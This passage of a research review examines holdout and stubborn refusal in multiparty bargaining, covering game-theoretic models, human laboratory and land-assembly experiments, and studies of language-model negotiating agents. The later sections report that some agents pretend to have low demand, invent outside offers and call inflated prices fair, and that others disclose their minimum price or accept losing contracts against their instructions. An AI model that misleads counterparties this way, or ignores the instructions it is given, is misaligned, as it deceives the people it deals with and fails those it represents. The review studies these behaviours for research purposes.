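A follow-up model by Piazolo (2024) adds a responder that may be unreliable. Under both rules, a responder is less willing to vote yes when the other is less reliable. This could matter for language-model agents, which sometimes misjudge what an offer is worth to them. If B expects C to vote no by mistake, B has less reason to reveal that it would accept.

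### Waiting for the other side to give in

Two rounds leave little time to learn from a refusal. *Reputational bargaining* models let the parties refuse for as long as they like. A party may be *stubborn*, always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less, or *flexible*, willing to settle for less but able to pretend to be stubborn.

Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, trace this approach to Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook. In Myerson's two-party model, one party has a small probability of being stubborn. If both parties are patient, that party can get close to the share a stubborn one would get, even if it is actually flexible. Each time it refuses, its opponent thinks it more likely to be stubborn, and eventually the opponent has no reason to keep waiting.

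*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) allowed both parties to be stubborn. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points and each demands 60. Each has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and each day of delay reduces what a party eventually gets by 5%. A party that gives in receives 40, so it loses about 2 points by waiting another day. It gains 20 if the other side gives in first, so it is willing to wait only if the other side has at least about a 10% chance of giving in that day.

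In equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. For party *j*, this rate is

λ_j = r_i(1 − α_j)/(α_i + α_j − 1)

where α_i and α_j are the shares that the parties demand and r_i is the rate at which delay costs party *i*. If flexible parties conceded more slowly than this, their opponents would give up at once. If they conceded faster, their opponents would all wait.

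The delay gradually separates flexible from stubborn parties, because only flexible ones give in. In the example, half of all negotiations end within three and a half days. The probability that a party still holding firm is stubborn rises from 10% at the start to 27% after ten days, 74% after twenty and 100% after 23. If both parties are stubborn, as in one case in a hundred, they never agree.

A flexible party gains nothing on average from this waiting, since it expects 40, which it could have had by conceding on the first day. Imitating a stubborn party helps only if the imitator has some advantage. If the first party has a 10% chance of being stubborn and the second a 5% chance, the second would need 30 days to establish its reputation, a week longer than the first. To make up the difference, the second has to give in at the start half the time. The first party then expects 50 and the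 second still 40.

Patience helps in the same way, and so does a smaller demand. A party that asks for less leaves more for its opponent, who then loses more by waiting. This gives flexible parties a reason to imitate stubborn parties with moderate demands rather than extreme ones. Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears in their model as the chance of facing a truly stubborn party approaches zero, provided that stubborn parties make a wide enough range of demands.

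Abreu and Gul had in mind uncertainty about a bargainer's posture, not its fallback, but a sincere objector can fill the same role as their stubborn party. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak (2019) in which each party has a secret minimum, and any share below it is worse than no deal. Parties with a high minimum always insist on it, and parties with a low one imitate them before eventually conceding, as in Abreu and Gul's model. A party that concedes therefore reveals that it was holding out, while one that keeps refusing only makes it more likely that its minimum really is high.

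In Basak's model, the parties agree immediately when evidence fully reveals the least each party would accept, but partial evidence may make the outcome less efficient. An imperfect test of an agent's motive, even if meant to reduce delay, might therefore also make the outcome less efficient.

Several changes to the model weaken the incentive to imitate or alter the timing of agreement. Fanning and Wolitzky discuss three that bear on negotiations among AI agents:

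- *The other side can leave.* Compte and Jehiel (2002) gave each party an outside option that was better than conceding to a stubborn opponent. A party that convinces its opponent that it is stubborn then drives the opponent away, so it has no reason to pretend, and flexible parties agree at once.
- *Some parties are stubborn only for a while.* Wolitzky (2011) considered a party that claims to be immovable, behaves accordingly for a long time and then accepts anything. If such parties are more common than truly immovable ones, it is worth waiting for them to give in. The hard-bargaining agents in Sarker and colleagues' games, which concede late, create a similar doubt about every firm refusal.
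- *Time runs out.* Fanning (2016) added a deadline at an uncertain date. When stubborn parties never change their demands, agreements cluster at the start and near the deadline, with few in between, and some talks fail altogether.

People do imitate stubborn bargainers when they know that some are present. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model. In some negotiations, subjects did not know whether they faced another person or a computer that never changed its demand. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, subjects made the computer's demand more often in these negotiations than when every opponent was human. But many still asked for an equal split, and delays were longer than the theory predicts.

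Fanning and Wolitzky also report that Heggedal and colleagues (2020) added outside options to this design. Subjects then imitated the aggressive computer less, as Compte and Jehiel's theory implies. But they also walked away too often, so the negotiations were no more efficient than before.

### Why more parties make the problem so much harder

With two parties, each has to track only one opponent's reputation, but with five, each has to estimate how likely each of the other four is to be stubborn. Its best move depends on all of these estimates, and every vote may change several of them. Miettinen and Vanberg say this is why reputational models soon become impossible to solve as parties are added. If a reputation could take only ten values, there would be 100 combinations with two parties and 100,000 with five, and a solution has to specify what every party does in each.

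Adding parties also changes the incentives to concede. When A, B and C must all agree, B may refuse to concede because it expects C to block the deal anyway, or because it hopes A will satisfy C out of A's own share. Fanning and Wolitzky listed finding a workable model of reputational bargaining among many parties as an open problem.

Ma (2023) solved a model of three-party bargaining under majority rule in which each party privately knows whether it is stubborn. According to Miettinen and Vanberg, the model has an efficient equilibrium in which a greater probability of being stubborn can raise or lower a party's payoff. Piazolo and Vanberg attribute the difference from two-party bargaining to the threat of exclusion, which removes the incentive to act tough. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that a party may gain from a weaker reputation for stubbornness, because the others will include it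 in more winning coalitions.

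## How much do people hold out in bargaining experiments?

In Baron and Ferejohn's basic model, parties who know each other's interests agree at once, but people in laboratory experiments still refuse proposals. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, half under majority rule and half under unanimity. In every round, each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and one vote was chosen at random to count. The sum shrank by 10% after each failed round. The students played 15 games, with new partners each time.

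The model predicts that a responder will accept a share of about 30% under either rule. In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of this gap arises because majority rule requires only one of the two responders to accept, while unanimity requires both. If each responder accepted 85% of the time, independently of the other, 98% of proposals would pass under majority rule and 72% under unanimity.

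Miller and Vanberg therefore also compared votes on similar offers. At the predicted level, responders rejected 48% of offers under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Above that level, they accepted about 90% under both rules. Having a veto thus made people harder to satisfy only when, in theory, they had little to lose by refusing.

Miller and Vanberg checked whether responders gained by refusing, using the 22 cases under unanimity in which a responder voted against the proposal that counted. These responders had turned down 28% on average and were offered 32% in the next round. Miller and Vanberg conclude that people refused because they correctly expected a better offer. But the second offer was a share of a smaller sum. The first offer was worth £5.60 and the second £5.76, so a responder gained 16 pence on average by refusing, provided that the second proposal passed, while the group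 as a whole lost £2.

Refusing an offer was riskier under majority rule than under unanimity. In the last ten games under majority rule, 78% of proposals gave one member nothing, so a responder who turned down an offer might get nothing in the next one. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%.

Miller and Vanberg also cite an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which only one of three members had a veto. That member received a larger share, as the theory predicts, but the veto caused more delay.

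### Larger groups and free timing

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) repeated the comparison with 101 students in groups of three or seven. This time, each failed round halved the remaining sum.

| First-round proposals that passed | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, 10% lost per round | 87% | 70% |
| Groups of three, 50% lost per round | 88% | 74% |
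| Groups of seven, 50% lost per round | 75% | 67% |

Proposals failed more often in the larger groups, even though individual responders were more likely to vote yes. Under unanimity, responders in groups of seven voted yes 91% of the time, compared with 84% in groups of three, but a proposal in a group of seven needed all six responders to vote yes. If the votes had been independent, only 57% of proposals would have passed. In fact 67% passed, presumably because responders tended to like or dislike the same proposals. Proposers in large groups also asked for an average of 1.54 times an equal share, compared with 1.16 times in small groups.

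Once they controlled for the offers, Miller and Vanberg found no general tendency to refuse more often under unanimity or in larger groups. They concluded that unanimity led to more rejections of low offers in groups of three, as in their first experiment, but this result depends on defining "low" as less than half under majority rule and less than a third under unanimity. Responders accepted offers below a third at similar rates, 54% under majority rule and 57% under unanimity. The evidence that a veto makes individuals bargain harder is therefore weaker than the evidence that it slows agreement.

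In both experiments, the computer decided whose proposal counted, and nobody could make a counteroffer before the sum shrank. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed these restrictions. They had 105 people in Vienna bargain in groups of three over 1,000 points, which lost 10% of their value every ten seconds. The screen showed the possible divisions as circles, and each person could select or leave a circle at any time. A deal required two people under majority rule, or all three under unanimity, to stay on the same circle for five seconds.

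Delay still occurred under both rules and was still greater under unanimity, so the fixed order of moves cannot be its only cause. Most majority games still ended with two people sharing the points and the third getting nothing. But the proposer's advantage was reversed in these games, and the person who proposed the final deal tended to receive less than the partner who accepted it. This is probably because the excluded person could immediately make a rival offer, so a proposer had to offer more points to keep a partner.

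### Fairness or rent?

Every player's fallback in these games is zero, so anyone who refuses a positive offer turns down money. A player who refuses 25% because she expects 32% in the next round is a holdout. One who would rather have nothing than accept an unequal division is closer to a sincere objector, although she would earn more money by accepting.

The experiment in which delay halved the sum helps to separate these motives. If a responder there refused 30%, an equal share of what remained would be worth only 17% of the original sum. To get her 30% back, she would need 60% of the remainder, and under unanimity both of the others would have to agree. She could not build a reputation for later games, because her partners changed each time. Responders in groups of three still refused 43% of the positive offers below a third under unanimity. Pursuit of rent is a poor explanation for most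 of those refusals.

For a given share of their own, voters were also less likely to accept when the proposer kept more. This effect was about half as strong as the effect of their own share. A voter who cared only about her own payoff would have no obvious reason to vote this way.

Proposers' concern for fairness was less durable. In Miller and Vanberg's earlier experiment, about half of the proposals in the first game under majority rule were equal three-way splits. That share fell below 15% in the last ten games, as students learned that they could leave someone out. Under unanimity, nearly equal proposals remained the norm, but self-interest also predicts nearly equal proposals in that experiment. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people may bring a habit of fairness into the laboratory and keep it only where it also works as a strategy. Similarly, *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form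 Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) found that stronger players earned more only when they could credibly threaten to exclude someone, and even then payoffs were more equal than theory predicted.

Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, in *A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout*, allow for both kinds of refusal. In their model, a proposer who wants to maximize his own payoff faces responders who are either strategic or "sincere". A strategic responder refuses when she expects to gain by it, while a sincere one refuses any offer below the minimum she finds acceptable. "Sincere" has a broader meaning here than it has had so far, because this minimum may be higher than the responder's fallback.

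To see why the number of responders matters in such a model, suppose a proposer makes one final offer to divide 100 points with a single responder, who is equally likely to be strategic or sincere. A strategic responder will take 1 point, but a sincere one insists on 40. Offering 40 guarantees the proposer 60 points, while offering 1 yields 99 half the time, or 49.5 on average. The proposer therefore offers 40, which either type accepts.

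If a second responder of the same kind is added and both must accept, offering 40 to each leaves the proposer only 20. Offering 1 to each leaves him 98 a quarter of the time, an average of 24.5. His best choice is to offer 40 to one and 1 to the other, which leaves him 59 half the time, an average of 29.5. The talks now fail half the time, although neither responder holds out strategically.

Swope and colleagues report that their model's predictions are consistent with laboratory data. This agreement gives only limited support for dividing responders into two types, because strategic responders can cast the same votes as sincere ones.

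### Holding out over land

Some experiments on land assembly measure holdout more directly because the researchers assign each seller a private value for her land. Cadigan and colleagues ran six treatments, which differed in the bargaining procedure, the number of periods and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under all the procedures and was profitable on average. Both sides started out more aggressively when they had several periods to bargain, and less aggressively when delay was costly. Despite frequent early refusals, nearly all exchanges eventually took place in the treatments with several periods. These treatments were more efficient overall than the single-period ones, even when delay cost money.

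In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) review a series of land experiments and also report that sellers earned more when they held out. On average, 9.8% of attempts to assemble land failed, and the rate in individual studies ranged from zero to 59.4%.

But these studies often count a seller as holding out if she asks for more than her land is worth to her. Winn and McCarter point out that in most earlier experiments, sellers had a cost of selling and earned nothing by keeping their land, so they could make money only by selling for more than that cost. Much of the recorded holdout may therefore be ordinary bargaining over price.

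In Winn and McCarter's own experiment, each of two sellers had a private value for her parcel, which she kept if no sale took place. The buyer did not know these values, but the researchers did, so they could tell whether a rejected offer would have been profitable. Sellers rejected profitable offers in 22.6% of cases. In 60% of cases, buyers made final offers below the level that would have maximized their expected profit. The parties lost 18.1% of the available surplus (18.8% in Winn and McCarter's published version), much of it because of low offers from buyers.

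A project can also fail when buyers bid optimally and sellers never hold out. In the single-period version of Winn and McCarter's model, the buyer's best offer to each seller is

β = (V + a)/3

where V is what the pair of parcels is worth to the buyer and a is the lowest value a seller might have. Suppose V is $250,000 and each seller's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $100,000 and $150,000. The buyer offers each about $116,667. Each seller has a one-in-three chance of valuing her land at less than that, so both accept only one time in nine. But the parcels are worth less to the sellers than to the buyer half the time. In nearly four cases out of ten, a worthwhile project therefore fails because of a sincere refusal.

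Winn and McCarter also tried two ways of weakening the sellers. When the buyer could purchase a less valuable substitute parcel elsewhere, sellers rejected only 6.7% of profitable offers, and the loss of surplus fell to 11.5%. When the buyer could force a sale (*eminent domain*), sellers rejected even fewer profitable offers, 4.3%, but the parties lost more of the surplus, 18.6%, because they spent money fighting over the price and some sellers had to give up land that was worth more to them than to the buyer.

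Competition between sellers also helped in other land experiments. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (2011) found that it reduced both holdout and the total price the buyer paid. Making delay costly also reduced holdout, but it lowered payoffs for buyers and sellers. Winn and McCarter describe a 2011 experiment by Cadigan's group in which a buyer needed only two of three parcels. All 64 groups succeeded, after 1.85 periods on average.

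In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (2011), sellers bargained more aggressively when the buyer approached them one at a time than when he dealt with them all at once. Contracts that bound the buyer even if he failed to acquire the other parcels increased delay and the chance of failure. This fits the theory of buying consent from one owner at a time.

DeSantis and colleagues' own experiment shows that holdout can become more frequent while doing less harm. In one treatment, each of four sellers had to declare a price, pay tax on it and sell if the buyer offered that much. Holdout was more frequent than in the control group, but the rate of successful assembly was more than 50% higher and the gains from trade were 124% higher.

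### When waiting is better for everyone

In all these experiments, delay either shrinks the surplus or leaves it unchanged. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) studied groups of three for whom waiting could increase the surplus. Each group started with $24 to divide. If a proposal failed or the proposer chose to wait, there was a 20% chance that the game ended and everyone got nothing. Otherwise a new round began with either $24 or a larger amount to divide, each equally likely. The larger amount was $48 for some groups and $96 for others.

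If a group always waits for $96, the expected value of waiting, W, satisfies

W = 0.8 × (0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × W)

which gives W = $64. Accepting the first $24 therefore costs the group $40 on average. With a larger sum of $48, waiting is worth $32, still $8 more than settling.

Under unanimity, each member must receive at least what she expects from waiting. In the $48 case, that is a third of $32, or $10.67. A proposer who gave this to both others would have only $2.67 of the $24 left, so he prefers to wait too. Under majority rule, he needs only one partner. If members expect small sums to pass, a partner expects $9.60 from refusing, so the proposer can offer her that amount and keep $14.40, while the third member gets nothing. These two gain by settling early, although the group as a whole loses.

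| Possible later sums | Rule | Predicted delay in the first round | Observed delay | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 or $48 | Majority | 0% | 52% | $26.50 |
| $24 or $48 | Unanimity | 100% | 83% | $26.13 |
| $24 or $96 | Majority | 100% | 76% | $47.13 |
| $24 or $96 | Unanimity | 100% | 96% | $56.25 |

Groups delayed more often under unanimity, as in Miller and Vanberg's experiments, but here the delay was usually worthwhile. When the sum could rise to $96, unanimity groups earned about $9 more than majority groups. When it could rise only to $48, earnings were almost the same, partly because more of the unanimity groups' games ended early by chance. In a third version, where the sum stayed at $24, earnings did not differ significantly between the rules.

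A refusal and the delay that follows it don't by themselves show that someone is seeking a rent. A member who votes against an equal split of the first $24 turns down $8, so she looks like a holdout in a record of votes. But if she expects a third of $64 by waiting, her extra money comes from a larger total, and the other members gain as much as she does. To identify rent-seeking, an observer needs to know what the parties expected to gain by waiting, and at whose expense.

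Fairness may also explain why majority groups waited in half of the $48 games, although theory predicted that they never would. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to members sharing more equally than predicted and facing less risk of being left out of later deals. If members expect later groups to share equally, they can expect $10.67 from waiting, so they have reason to refuse an immediate $8 even without a veto.

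## Do language-model agents hold out when told only to bargain well?

People in laboratory games turn down offers that would earn them money, some because they expect a better offer and some because they find the division unfair. To test whether language models do the same unprompted, an experimenter has to tell each agent to serve its own side and let it choose its tactics. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, did this in four studies in which three representatives faced a single final offer.

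### A veto and the request before it

In Ali's main experiment, one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played all three representatives through separate calls. Each had instructions to get the highest payoff for its own group. The menu had four plans, including the fallback that every group would receive if the vote failed. One representative, here called the requester, made a public, nonbinding request for a plan. Another, the proposer, then chose one plan for all three to vote on under the unanimity rule.

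Ali reports one game in detail. The figures in brackets show each group's gain or loss compared with the fallback.

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the requester | 51 (+10) | 58 (+16) | 60 (+18) |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 (+36) | 33 (−9) | 71 (+29) |
| Another compromise | 57 (+16) | 47 (+5) | 50 (+8) |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer passed over the request and offered the plan that paid its own group 77. The requester voted no and the other two voted yes, so all three groups got the fallback. The requester was a sincere objector, since accepting would have cost its group 9 points, and it had already asked for a plan that would have left every group better off. The deal failed because of the proposer, which had sole control over what came to a vote, though anyone who saw only the votes would blame the requester. The proposer's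 own group also lost, getting 41 when the requested plan would have paid it 57.

The same thing happened throughout the last 60 games. Two copies of the proposer each made one offer per game, 120 in total. All 37 offers that would have benefited all three groups passed. The requester vetoed the other 83, each of which would have lowered its group's score. In all 60 games, it had asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups.

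That last result is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. Ali built the menus so that the proposer's favourite plan hurt the requester and the requester's own best plan was one of the two compromises, so a purely selfish requester would have made the same request every time. The votes are more informative, because a spoiler would have voted against at least some of the 37 offers that helped everyone, and this representative never did.

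In 16 of those 37 cases, the requester also accepted less than it had asked for. It voted for the compromise that favoured the proposer, equivalent to 47 points instead of 58 in the game above. The people in Miller and Vanberg's experiments were less willing to accept low offers, although they had further rounds to come and the two games are not directly comparable.

None of this shows that the model would not hold out, because Ali's game gave it no reason to. Ali's voters had no later round in which a better offer might come, unlike C in the 120-point example. A representative that refused a gain of 5 would have lost it, so even a model inclined to hold out should have voted yes.

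Ali also chose the model partly for its voting. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 23 of 24 test questions correctly and reject all six losing offers in which its vote was pivotal. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters answered 22 correctly and was excluded. During the games, each voter saw a direct comparison of its payoff from the offer with its fallback. The flawless record on 120 offers therefore comes from a model that had already shown it could vote in its own interest and was given the comparison it needed to do so.

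### Proposers who forget to count votes

Ali used two copies of the proposer to find out why proposers kept making offers that were bound to fail, even though the voters behaved so predictably. Both copies saw the full table of payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw, beside each plan, the number of groups that would gain from it. In the game above, those numbers were 3, 2, 3 and 0.

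When the proposer saw the counts, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 in 60 games to 31. In 26 games, such a deal passed only with the counts, and in one game only without them. The increase was 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5. An earlier set of 60 games had shown a larger increase, from 1 to 37, but there the proposer with the counts also got a reminder of the three-vote threshold, while the proposer without them did not. Ali ran the later experiment to remove that difference.

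The proposer could have worked out the counts from the table, so seeing them would have given it little reason to change its mind if it had deliberately gambled on the requester backing down. Many of the failed offers therefore look like oversights, in which the agent picked its own best plan without considering who would vote for it.

Even with the counts, proposers did little better than chance. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have produced a mutually beneficial offer half the time. Proposers made such an offer in 10% of games without the counts and 52% with them. Forwarding the requester's plan would have produced one in all 60 games. The counts also did not make the proposers shrewd bargainers. A proposer that expected everyone to vote for any plan that benefited them should always have offered the compromise that gave its own group more, but proposers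 with the counts chose it 14 times and the requester's plan 17 times.

Ali's first study, with the older model GPT-4.1, compared voting rules. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of eight plans benefited all three. One representative made an opening offer, the other two replied with counteroffers, and the first then made a final offer. Ali ran each game twice under each rule, once with the messages that accompanied the counteroffers and once without, for 24 final votes per rule.

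Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 votes replaced the fallback, each time at the expense of one group. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 did, and both deals benefited all three groups. The veto thus protected the group that stood to lose, as the models of Miller, Montero and Vanberg suggest it would. But the other 22 unanimity votes left all three groups with the fallback, although one of the available plans would have helped them all.

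In those 22 failures, the compromise that helped everyone never reached the final vote, so holdouts at that vote did not cause them. The two responding representatives never named it in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity. When Ali replayed the 12 unanimity negotiations and asked for new final offers, proposers with the standard instructions offered the compromise once. Proposers who also saw how many groups would gain, and were told to assume that each group would vote accordingly, offered it nine times. Nobody voted on the replayed offers. In six further games where interests did not conflict, every final vote adopted the plan that was best for everyone, so GPT-4.1 could reach agreement when the choice was easy.

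Ali acknowledges the results' limits. The payoffs were public, the menus were short, and a single model played all the roles in each study. Each experiment followed up on surprises in the previous one, and Ali did not correct the statistics for the number of comparisons across the whole series. The main finding, about the counts, rests on one model under one rule in work by a single author. It is good evidence that a language model's veto can simply be an objection to a bad offer. Whether such a model would refuse a good offer to get a better one remains to be tested in games with multiple rounds and private information.

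### Pretending to have less to gain

Most experiments with those features involve a buyer and a seller rather than a group. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with one another over a supply contract in 9,840 negotiations. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it at $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and delay reduces the value of a deal.

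A high-demand buyer may want to pass for a low-demand one, much as a holdout in the 120-point example wants to pass for a sincere objector. This tactic helps a buyer in a weak bargaining position. With Liang and Xu's numbers, the best contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. If the buyer is much less patient than the seller, in theory it gets only about 13% of the surplus, or $280 on the large contract. A high-demand buyer that takes the small contract on the same terms keeps about $360, because it is almost certain to sell all 40 units. If the two sides split the surplus equally, pretending to have low demand would leave the buyer with $720 instead of $1,080.

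Liang and Xu classified the agents' strategies turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand buyers in an average of 13.8% of their turns. Low-demand buyers, who have no reason to imitate the other type, did so in 1.3%. They tried to prove that their demand really was low in 64.7% of turns, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. The agents had not been told to imitate the other type or distinguish themselves from it, so the models seem to have some capacity for strategic pretence without being instructed to use it.

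But high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones least when they were impatient, which is when imitation should help them in theory. They may not have lost much by this, because sellers were softer than predicted and left impatient buyers about 40% of the surplus. At that share, the calculation above makes honesty the better policy. The buyers could not have known this in advance, though, so their honesty hardly shows good judgment.

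The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, after 2.98 rounds on average, whereas fully rational agents in the theoretical benchmark would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds mostly to a search for good terms, although the delay could look like holding out. Sellers who moved first tended to propose about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels, which is the right quantity for neither type of buyer and leaves room for improvement in later rounds. The most capable models took the longest, 3.25 rounds, but their final contracts came closest to the best possible total.

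One comparison looks more like holding out for money. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it bargained for 2.46 rounds and earned $931 on average. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini settled after 2.03 rounds and earned $680. A seller that keeps 90% of a deal's value after each round of delay loses about 4% by waiting the extra 0.43 rounds, but GPT-5.2's profit was 37% higher. Liang and Xu conclude that the stronger model earns more because it is willing to delay. But swapping the roles also changed the buyer, and GPT-5.2 may have made better offers, so waiting may not explain the whole difference.

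Bluffing about a fallback is simpler than imitating another type of buyer, and language models sometimes do it without being told to. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in a house sale where the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The model o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. Such claims became more common when the prompt left out details of the house and of recent sales nearby. The figures don't show that models invent fallbacks more often than people do, because the gap is small and GPT-4.1 did the initial labelling of tactics, with labels that agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

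In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller who could get $1.29 elsewhere offered the item at $1.95, about 51% more, and called this a "fair price". The buyer did not know the seller's alternative. This is ordinary salesmanship and very different from refusing a good offer, but a holdout needs the same willingness to mislead.

Models also refuse in ways that earn them nothing. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) illustrates a "refuser" style of bargaining with a GPT-4o-mini seller that would have gained from any price above 30.9 and faced a buyer prepared to pay up to 51.6. The seller opened at 90, rejected a single counteroffer with a remark about its minimum threshold, and ended the talks, so it could not get a better offer. In a transcript from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller turned down a final price of 26, which would have given it six sevenths of the gain (3.6, against 0.6 for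 the buyer), and no trade took place. These single conversations don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can reject a profitable offer that a competent holdout would have accepted.

### Models that give too much away

Other studies found that language models conceded too much. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program that estimated what other players would accept. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The program made greedy proposals that the others often rejected, but its groups still achieved the largest gains, up to 80% of the possible total. In the version with three kinds of chip, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips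 as they asked for, while the language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

Both language models date from 2024, and no player in this game had a veto, since a trade needed only one acceptance. The result is still relevant to holdouts because the models gave up value to get their offers accepted quickly, even though nothing in their instructions encouraged generosity.

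Holding out also requires some idea of what the other side will give up. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can profit from that knowledge. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a certain model of car would demand a concession in return.

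Sellers who were told the buyer's priorities used them to please the buyer instead of bargaining harder. The information raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal contract. The sellers had understood the information, since their reasoning identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early. When a seller gave way on the car's model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way instead. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

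Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give up and in exchange for what. The contracts became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The main findings also held for a second model, DeepSeek-R1.

Shah and colleagues also found models whose prices did not reflect bargaining strength. The researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. With full details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's typical price was $235,000 whether the seller was in a strong position or a desperate one, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in every scenario. Some sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, against instructions, which leaves a seller little leverage to hold out for more.

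The weakest models sometimes make concessions that are plainly mistakes. In Liang and Xu's study, the older models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their prompts told them to reject such terms. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the best models. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two models that do not reason before they answer. Sarker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-Mini.

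### Differences between models

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that language models are soft by nature. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, gave fifteen agents $100 each and identical instructions to keep as much of it as possible, while another agent asked them for donations. The share of games in which an agent refused the opening request ranged from 27% to 100%. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. (Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.)

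Training can greatly change how readily a model refuses. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tries to persuade someone, it went from giving away 12% of its money to giving away 84%. The dialogues contained hardly any examples of saying no. Training another small model to copy two agents that never lost reduced its losses from 95% to 1%. A request for a gift creates no surplus to divide, so none of these refusals was a holdout. But if readiness to refuse depends this much on training, a result for one model, such as Ali's for Qwen3-Next-80B, may not apply to another.

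The newest models in this literature show little sign of bargaining softly. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a one-shot game about sunk costs. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is useless to anyone else. The buyer then names a price, which the seller can accept or reject. Once the seller has spent the money, even $1,000 is better than nothing. The last landowner in a sequence exploits the same weakness, but here the buyer has the advantage.

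When Yao and colleagues asked buyers what they would pay for an adapted product, every one offered $1,000 or less on this scale. Sellers expected this, and none adapted the product in 288 games without a contract. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, 41.5% of human pairs went ahead with the adaptation in the same situation. The agents had instructions to maximize profit, but removing those instructions in a further experiment made no difference to whether sellers adapted the product.

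Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would exercise an option to buy the product even without the adaptation. No seller then paid for the adaptation, so the agents did not adapt merely because a contract included an option, as they might have if they were reciting a textbook answer. However, all the amounts were public and a model had to think only two or three moves ahead, which is much easier than estimating a hidden fallback from a series of refusals.

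These sellers behaved like Ali's voters facing a final offer. All the games without a contract ended in a sale, nearly always at a price of zero or the smallest amount the buyer could offer. An agent that follows its incentives this closely might well hold out if its fallback were hidden and another offer could follow, but these games did not test that, because sellers could not gain by holding out.

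### The missing test

Settling this question would require an experiment with at least three parties, binding votes, more than one round, and agents that are not instructed to obstruct. No known published experiment has all these features. Some come close, but in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, one agent is prompted to prefer no deal.

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents that prefer either red or blue try over several rounds to agree on one colour. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer stubborn moves than the other models and was among the three most successful at reaching consensus. But the agents have only two colours to choose from, so they cannot reject an acceptable offer to get a slightly better one, and no vote binds the group.

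Counting failed deals would not be enough to show that agents hold out, either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when none of them had a preference about which one. Agreement was unreliable even with no saboteur in the group, and larger groups did worse. A breakdown among agents that do have preferences may therefore have no strategic cause.

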